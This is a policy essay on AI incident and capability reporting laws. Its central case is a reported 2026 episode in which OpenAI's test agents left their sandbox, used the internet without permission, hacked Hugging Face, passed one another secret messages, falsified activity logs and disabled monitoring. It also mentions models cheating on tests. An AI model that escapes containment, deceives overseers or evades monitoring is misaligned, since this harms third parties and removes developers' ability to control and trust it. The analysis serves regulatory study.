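| Cyber offence | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment |
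| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber risk in its older Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) describes how the company moved Astra into isolated testing and committed to outside evaluation. OpenAI announced the possible capability before it was certain, as a good notification rule would require. But the company chose when to announce it, and another developer with the same result could have said nothing.

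### What is known about compliance

The most detailed public allegation under SB 53 concerns a developer's published framework rather than a missing incident report. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's May framework describes assessing models in four categories and assigning each a tier. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

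OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI has some basis for arguing about the tiers, because it promises them only "where appropriate and practicable" in its framework and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The lack of loss-of-control results in the release documents is harder to explain. The framework states that OpenAI currently estimates this risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a developer carries out under its framework. If OpenAI made the assessment, it should have published a summary. If it did not, it is hard to see how it followed its own framework.

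In a similar dispute in February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own rules required for high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". Because a company that writes its own rules can also claim to know best what they mean, vague promises are safer for it than precise ones.

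OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

California was already investigating OpenAI and served it with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November the attorney general sued, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The attorney general also called OpenAI a public nuisance in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*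 (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than anything in SB 53, and it does not depend on whether a developer missed a reporting deadline.

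## Why did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion fall outside the reporting laws?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

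### What OpenAI knew, and when

The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long series of actions without a person directing each one. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
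| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access over the next few days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

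Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. This matters for any deadline that runs from discovery, because one team in a company can know facts that another does not. If the May events had been reportable and the team had discovered them on 26 May, California's 15-day deadline would have been 10 June, a month before the intrusion. If discovery instead means the moment OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after its public notice.

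### The four parts of the definition

SB 53 requires a report only for a critical safety incident. Three of the four parts of that definition clearly did not apply.

| Part of the definition | The intrusion |
|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage |
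| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but no known death or injury followed |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the deception part one element at a time. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR and Redwood report later gave much better evidence of deception. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

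California's AI law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the exclusion arguably does not apply. That seems a better reading than the one in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI also found agents communicating without permission during training, when they were not under evaluation.

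The remaining element is whether the intrusion showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the intrusion caused little financial damage and no injuries, which is far less harm than mass casualties. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the dangers it covers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the intrusion revealed no material increase in risk.

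The law does not say how large an increase in risk has to be to count as material. If an incident showed that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the risk would be ten times higher than people had thought, but a catastrophe would still be very unlikely. Lawyers could disagree about whether that increase is material.

OpenAI therefore had a respectable argument for not reporting, though a cautious developer could have filed a report on the same facts. The developer has to answer the hardest question, whether an event shows greater risk, before the state has any information. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to supply the evidence for answering it.

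New York's and Illinois's laws would not have covered the intrusion even if they had been in force, since they use the same definition. Europe's rules are broader and count a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement.

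### The August hearing

A California State Assembly committee held a hearing on 10 August about the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

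This is sensible as a general principle, since the state's emergency office probably doesn't need to know if a thief steals an OpenAI employee's laptop. But it is a weak reason for leaving out an attack that the company's own models carried out. Snow was also speaking 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, when the public evidence of deception was weaker.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. With a threshold this high, the state would expect to receive no reports whether or not developers were complying.

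Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from voluntary disclosure, which had its own limits. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards and response had worked.

Even so, they and OpenAI published far more than SB 53 would have required. A report under the law is little more than a summary, and it doesn't have to mention earlier similar events, which a US nuclear operator must include in its written report. If California had lowered its threshold without asking for more detail, the state would have learned that something had happened in July, but not necessarily that there had been signs of it in May.

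### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The final text the California Legislature passed partly supports him. It required developers to tell the attorney general about an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Two of the four ways an incident could qualify fit the intrusion well: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required deception or an injury, and the definition did not exclude evaluations.

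But all four ways also required that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties and, in some cases, damage of at least $500 million. OpenAI could have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that a break-in with limited losses showed no such increase. Wiener is right that his first bill was broader, and it would have made a report more likely, but he overstates how clearly it applied.

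An earlier report would have been more useful than one in July, when OpenAI went public a day after it identified its models. If the unauthorized internet use in May had counted as a critical failure of controls, the attorney general could have learned of it by early June. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly outside audit from January 2026. An auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, but an audit in March would have been too early to catch what the agents did in May.

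### The same facts under the older rules

No regulator in nuclear safety, public health or finance has ruled on the intrusion, so what follows is analysis.

An isolated test environment serves the same purpose for a model with dangerous skills as a containment structure does for a reactor. An equivalent of the eight-hour nuclear rule on failed containments would have required OpenAI to call a regulator when its team saw agents on the internet in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. The team would not have needed to understand how the agents had got there or what they might do next before making the call.

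A full written report, due within 60 days, would have arrived around 25 July, too late to prevent anything. The case therefore supports the quick telephone notices that the US nuclear industry wants to drop, provided the regulator would have acted on one.

Such a rule could produce too many calls. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI developers how often their internal models have exceeded their permissions in the past year, and how many of those events they disclosed. Without a count of these events, it is hard to know whether a regulator could cope. If there were thousands, the rule could be limited to cases in which a model got outside the developer's own network.

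The International Health Regulations do not apply to computer intrusions, but the four questions in Annex 2 are fairly easy to adapt. "International spread" can become spread beyond the developer's systems, and "travel or trade restrictions" can become limits that governments or customers might place on the developer.

| Adapted question | Late May | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No known harm | Debatable, since the agents took only limited data |
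| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Debatable | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of spread? | Yes, agents could reach the internet | Yes, agents had entered another company's systems |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions? | Probably not | Debatable |

By 20 July, two answers were clearly yes, which was enough to require notification. In May, the result depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as unexpected. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but, as Arnold and Llerena recall, METR had already reported that models routinely cheated on its hardest tests. Health officials faced the same difficulty with drug-resistant bacteria. Under the health rules, a country in this position should consult the WHO in confidence.

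The WHO can also demand a first reply to outside reports within 24 hours. An AI regulator with the same power could have responded to Hugging Face's notice on 16 July by asking every leading developer whether its models were responsible. OpenAI might then have checked its tests two days before its own alert went off.

Of the reporting laws, securities law would have produced a warning last. Neither company was listed, so neither had to file a Form 8-K. If Hugging Face had been listed, it could reasonably have concluded that the loss of limited internal data was immaterial and either reported it under the form's voluntary item or said nothing. OpenAI had more at stake, because it delayed some of its training and faced possible lawsuits. But if it was worth $500 billion and expected the intrusion to cost it $500 million, the loss would have been 0.1 per cent of its value, which many investors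 would ignore.

If OpenAI had decided on Monday 20 July that the intrusion was material, its filing would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after it told the public. In May it would have had almost nothing to report, because the agents had not yet cost the company anything investors would notice.

### Proposals for a broader duty

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past "a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may be too narrow. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October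 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's wording could miss a failure like that, because it need not involve a third party.

GovAI's brief, published in September, goes further by proposing that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the most serious ones, and it suggests testing legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Such a rule could have covered the signs in May, which OpenAI's version might not have.

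*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, calls OpenAI a public nuisance and alleges a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants civil penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits OpenAI made from the conduct at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

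Much of the dispute is about access to information. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has tested these allegations yet. But four months after the intrusion, the state was suing OpenAI partly over facts that a broader reporting duty could have required the company to disclose routinely.

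*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, treats SB 53 as a critical first step towards better evidence about AI risks. It argues that California must now make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, but also warns that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules. That concern is weaker for reporting rules than for most regulation, because a poor reporting rule is fairly easy to correct and regulators could learn from the reports how to correct it.

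California published its own recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes expanding incident reporting and requiring independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Testing during training is a useful addition because that is when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet.

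The recommendations are not yet law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York's and Illinois's reporting duties also begin in January, and they use the definition that the intrusion did not clearly meet.

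## Can a capability be reported like an event?

The break-in at Hugging Face happened on particular days, and the victim noticed it. A model's ability to carry out such a break-in is harder to report because it has no victim and no obvious date, but disclosure rules in finance, nuclear safety and public health already address some of the same difficulties.

### When does the clock start?

A developer can date a capability only by when it was measured. Suppose a model fails to take over a simulated power station in a test on 1 March, then succeeds when the developer tests it again on 1 June. The model gained the ability at some point in those three months, and probably nobody will ever know when.

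If nobody knows when something began, the deadline for reporting it can run from its discovery. US nuclear operators already report faults that have no clear beginning. At Davis-Besse, workers knew the date they found the hole that acid had made in the reactor's lid, though nobody could say on which day the lid had become unsafe.

Even discovering a capability can take weeks, because confidence builds as results come in. For example, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of tests and expert assessments of its Astra model led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Like the top hacking tier in OpenAI's newer framework, Critical describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out new kinds of attack, without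 human help.

OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day. It told a journalist first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and published its own statement the same day. It published no test scores. It promised to work with government agencies on testing the model, but did not say it had told any of them beforehand.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This time OpenAI published some results, but no technical details of two previously unknown software flaws that Astra had found during testing. OpenAI was still reporting those flaws to the software's maintainers. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

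If a law had required OpenAI to give notice within 72 hours of its first conclusion, the notice would have been due on 9 August. With a 72-hour period starting from a final determination on 1 September, it would have been due on 4 September, a day after the release. A deadline for reporting capabilities is therefore much more useful if it runs from reasonable belief rather than certainty.

Announcing a doubt in public risks people hearing it as a fact. In late August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that Astra had "hit" a critical threshold, although OpenAI had not yet concluded this. An official who received the notice in confidence could have asked how strong the evidence was.

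### Tools, attempts and effort

A model's score depends on how people test it. Better tools, clearer instructions or more time will usually improve the result. The number of attempts also matters a great deal. If a model succeeds at a task in 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The 89 per cent figure is the one that matters to an attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked and loses little by failing.

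Safeguards also change the result. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking skill with the special access it planned to offer for defensive security work, rather than in the form ordinary users would get. This was the right choice for measuring a dangerous capability, because someone who stole the model might be able to remove its safeguards.

Sometimes a developer has not yet done the work that would show whether its model has a capability. Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that AI developers told the US National Security Agency (NSA) they could plausibly break encryption with more compute. It is debatable whether a model already has an ability that would appear only after a much larger and more expensive search.

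The best reply to these objections is that a report can state the test conditions, including the tools, the number of attempts and the cost. The developer would report its strongest result, since attackers will also look for the method that works best. But of two developers with equally capable models, the one that tests harder would have to report first, which is unfair. A reassuring result also goes out of date when someone builds better tools, which is why OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on capability.

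### A score just below the threshold

Even a careful test gives only an estimate. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 64 times and succeeds 13 times, or about 20 per cent, while the law requires a report at 25 per cent. The standard error measures how much the score would vary by chance if the developer repeated the test. Here it is about 5 percentage points:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 64) = 0.05

If the rule uses the best estimate, the developer does not have to report, because 20 is less than 25. If it uses the 95 per cent one-sided upper bound, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the score and gets about 28 per cent, so it must report. The two rules lead to very different mistakes. The table gives the chance of a report for models with different true success rates, assuming the standard error stays at 5 points.

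| True success rate | Chance of a report, best estimate | Chance of a report, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 36% |
| 20% | 16% | 74% |
| 25% | 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 84% | More than 99% |

Under the best-estimate rule, a model exactly at the threshold goes unreported half the time, and one well above it, at 30 per cent, still goes unreported about one time in six. Under the upper-bound rule, developers would report nearly all of these models, but they would also often have to file needless reports on models well below the threshold.

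The choice depends on how the loss from a missed capability, *M*, compares with the loss from a needless report, *N*. Under the best-estimate rule, a developer reports roughly when the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold, which makes sense only if *M* and *N* are equal. Under the upper-bound rule, it reports when the chance is more than about 5 per cent, which makes sense if *M* is 19 times *N*. In the example, the chance is about 16 per cent if the developer has no other evidence. For a skill that could help someone cause mass deaths, a ratio of 19 seems low, so the upper bound is the better choice. It also sets in advance how probable a harm of a given size must be to require a report, which materiality leaves to judgement.

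The upper-bound rule also rewards more thorough testing. If the developer runs 256 attempts and the score is still 20 per cent, the standard error halves to 2.5 points and the upper bound falls to about 24 per cent, so the developer no longer has to report. Under the best-estimate rule, it would have had no reason to run the extra tests.

Neither rule corrects for poor testing methods. The standard error measures only chance variation, so if better tools would have raised the score to 40 per cent, even the upper bound of 28 per cent is far too low.

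### Avoiding the answer

The developer both runs the test and must report the result, so it can avoid reporting by not running the test. It may have good financial reasons to do so. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company also said tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Laxminarayan and Malani's model of outbreak reporting predicts the same behaviour in governments, which have less reason to look for outbreaks they would not want to report.

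Developers are probably less tempted to avoid testing their models for hacking skills than for the ability to help make biological weapons. Customers pay for models that are good at finding software flaws, and a developer has to measure that skill to improve it. Few customers would pay for a model that can help design a pathogen, so a developer gains little from finding out that its model can.

An inspector could easily spot a skipped test, but a developer could instead run a test with few attempts, weak tools and simple instructions, and truthfully report that the model failed it. Compute thresholds don't have this problem, because a developer would almost always know roughly how much computation it used to train a model.

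The upper-bound rule deals with part of the problem. If a model scores about 20 per cent on only 16 attempts, the standard error is 10 points and the upper bound is about 36 per cent, so the developer would have to report. With no attempts at all, the developer could not rule out a success rate of 100 per cent. A law could therefore presume that an untested frontier model has the capability until the developer produces evidence that it does not, so that developers could not avoid reporting by not testing.

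A presumption would not catch a developer that ran a thousand attempts with poor tools, because the developer's estimate would be precise but wrong. Someone else would have to examine the test to find the error. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord on AI safety, which six US companies had signed in September, as a set of voluntary commitments. Auditors could make weak tests much harder to hide, but only if they can rerun the tests with better methods. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may also hesitate to embarrass its client.

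A duty to test well would be hardest on small developers. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warned in Fortune that OpenAI's proposals for stricter monitoring in California would push costs onto newer companies and protect established ones, though he accepted that such safeguards might be necessary. His objection is fair for models far behind the frontier, but a small company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it.

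### When tests wear out

A test that separates strong models from weak ones today may no longer do so in a year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. If a law based its reporting threshold on this test, regulators could not use the scores to distinguish Astra from a more dangerous successor, because neither could score higher.

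OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. This makes the model look more capable than it is.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. But small new tests give imprecise results. If a model tries 20 tasks once each and succeeds at half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a regulator would learn little from a result near the threshold.

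The best reply is to define the capability in the rule and leave the choice of test to guidance that changes more often. Nuclear emergency classes work this way. Every plant uses the same definitions but chooses the instrument readings it uses to apply them. OpenAI's Critical threshold likewise describes what a model can do without naming a test. When ExploitBench stopped being useful, OpenAI could still ask experts to test Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and Astra broke into both.

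This makes the trigger less clear-cut. Experts can disagree about what counts as a "well-defended" system, and the developer will be tempted to choose the interpretation that suits it. A regulator could approve the tests in advance and replace them when they stop being useful, but it would need staff who understand the models about as well as the developer does.

### Reports that help attackers or rivals

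Unlike a report of a car crash, which does not help anyone cause another, a report that a model has found a way to break a cipher might help someone else break it, even if the report leaves out the method.

A criminal group might consider spending $10 million to look for a weakness worth $100 million to it. If it thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of success, the search is worth only $5 million on average, so it will not bother. If it then learns that someone has found such a weakness, it may raise its estimate to 30 per cent. The search is now worth $30 million, although the group has learned nothing about how to do it. A rival developer that learns a capability exists can reason the same way, and may take more risks to catch up.

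The danger depends on how specific the report is. OpenAI said publicly in August that a model might be extremely good at hacking, but did not identify any particular system. A report that a model has broken one widely used algorithm narrows attackers' search considerably.

How openly a developer can report a capability also depends on whether anyone uses what the model has broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks in some detail, one of which seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anthropic could be this open because the findings did not affect any system in real use.

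When a report could do harm, the usual practice is to tell an authority first. The authority can warn the people who have to fix the problem, and the public hears about it once there is something to do. But waiting is also risky, because others may make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, which suggests that a third group could do so before long. Both companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

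### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The cryptography case followed the pattern of telling an authority first and is a useful test of how well this works. The table is based mainly on Caputo and colleagues' account.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke, and to whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not public | Anthropic and OpenAI, to the US government | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
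| 30 November | Anthropic, to the public | A separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption standards |
| 2 December | The NSA, to operators of sensitive networks | Advice to speed up the switch to the newer standards, citing discoveries by AI companies |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other US bodies, to the public | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies, to the public | Support for a faster switch |
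| 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency, to journalists | The discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, to the public | Each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

The companies and the US government named no affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact dates of discovery.

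Telling the government first allowed some preparation before the public heard of the weaknesses. By then, the newer standards were available, the NSA had published advice on what to replace, and Anthropic and OpenAI had decided to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The secrecy did not hold very well, though. The NSA's official advice told operators to look for several methods, including some common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, but did not list RSA, another widely used method. From this, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred within hours, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* on 2 December, that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed.

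Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials confirmed neither version. The NSA probably could not have avoided such guesses, because advice that people can act on has to specify what to replace. The vagueness may have left defenders less certain than attackers needed to be, since an attacker can try the most likely target.

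The announcements were also confusing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA urged operators to "immediately accelerate" their switch on the same day it joined in telling the public there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both messages can be true, because replacing encryption takes years. But Anthropic's unrelated paper had come out two days earlier, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. It would have been better to start with a single announcement like the one on 5 December.

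Meanwhile, the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. Everyone the companies or the government had briefed had price-sensitive information before ordinary investors did. Securities law exists partly to prevent this, so a confidential notice about an AI capability probably needs its own ban on trading.

Other governments depended on what the United States chose to tell them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. A country without such a channel may have had to rely on the public advice. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, the WHO can share a report with all member states once certain conditions are met.

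The NSA is also an awkward recipient for this kind of report, because it collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks. A weakness that nobody else knows about could help it collect that intelligence. It is reassuring that the NSA pushed for a faster fix in this case, but outsiders cannot tell how long it waited before doing so. Constantin adds that, according to Axios, the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models.

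A list of dangerous capabilities might not have covered these findings. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers exploiting flaws in computer systems and attacking well-defended targets, and a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption does not clearly fit either. In their joint statement, the NSA and the other agencies traced the danger to the models' general ability to solve hard mathematical problems. The old health regulations had the same gap when SARS appeared, because they listed specific diseases and SARS was not one of them.

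## What would a capability notification rule built from these precedents look like?

Researchers have proposed several reporting rules that go further than current law. Only one of the four proposals below requires a report on the basis of a capability alone. The other three require a report only after an event, though two of them cover some events that harm nobody.

### Four existing proposals

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a practice from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw privately tell those who can fix it before announcing it. Dual-use capabilities are ones that could do serious harm but may also help with defence. A finder, usually the developer but sometimes an outside tester, would report such a capability to a coordinator, ideally a US government office. The coordinator would pass important reports to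 "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them.

In one hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result, and agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. The scenario is optimistic, but it shows why reporting a capability before it causes harm could be useful.

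The weak point of such a rule is its definition of a dangerous capability. Many of the 66 experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed considered current definitions too vague. A vague definition can lead some companies to report too much to avoid liability and others to stay silent for fear that a report falls outside the law's protection. The proposal also calls for reporting deadlines but does not specify any.

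Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* bases the trigger on the developer's own claims. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. It might claim that the model cannot help an amateur attack the power grid. The developer would have to tell a government agency about any event that weakened such a claim, within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then investigate and order every developer to fix the same weakness.

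This settles in advance much of the argument about what must be reported. But a developer could reduce what it has to report by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. His regime also covers only released models, so a dangerous test result from an unreleased model would not trigger a report.

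Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, deal with a later decision, which is whether an incident needs an international response. They reduced 27 possible criteria to eight, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident out of scope, for example because a country has excluded military uses?
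3. Does it require immediate escalation? This covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a model escaping its developer's control.
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders in a way that needs a joint response?
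7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences abroad?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a risk to other developers or countries?

The test can lead to escalation, a lower-level alert or no action. When the researchers tried it on ten real cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Because the test begins with causation, it can exclude a serious case while evidence of AI's role is still limited. The proposal also does not settle which institution would receive the reports.

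The exercise showed why existing rules miss incidents. Some apply only once harm is confirmed, but *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) points out that a developer whose model has been stolen is unlikely to see what the thief does with it. Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time and use legal terms that are hard to apply quickly. They tend to look for single events even when the danger is a lasting condition, as a capability is.

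Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a brief for the Social Science Research Council, propose an AI item for Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cyber incidents. A listed company would tell investors when an AI failure had a material effect on its business, for example if a bank's model mispriced loans. They reject capability thresholds as arbitrary and abstract.

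The evidence offered that investors are missing something is a set of 7,856 filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified the tone of those with enough text, rating about two thirds positive and 18 per cent negative. Most of the filings concerned deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. The mostly positive tone may partly reflect a boom in which there was more good news than bad.

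Such an item would not cover a dangerous capability that had not yet affected the business. It also would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both private when the brief appeared. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose reversing legal changes from 2012 that made it easier for large companies to stay private.

### An illustrative rule

None of the four proposals combines a defined capability threshold, a fixed deadline and a way to catch developers that fail to report. The rule below, an illustration that no government has proposed, tries to combine all three. It would cover every frontier model, released or not, and developers would send notices to a single national office with technical staff, much like the coordinator in the 2024 proposal.

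| Part | What the rule would require | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Listed capabilities | Always notify | The WHO's always-notifiable diseases |
| Other capabilities | Notify if two of four answers are yes | The Annex 2 instrument |
| Clock | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Doubt | Consult the office in confidence | Article 8 of the IHR |
| Grade | The office gives a provisional grade and revises it | INES |
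| Testing | Every 90 days and after any major change | Companies' quarterly reports |
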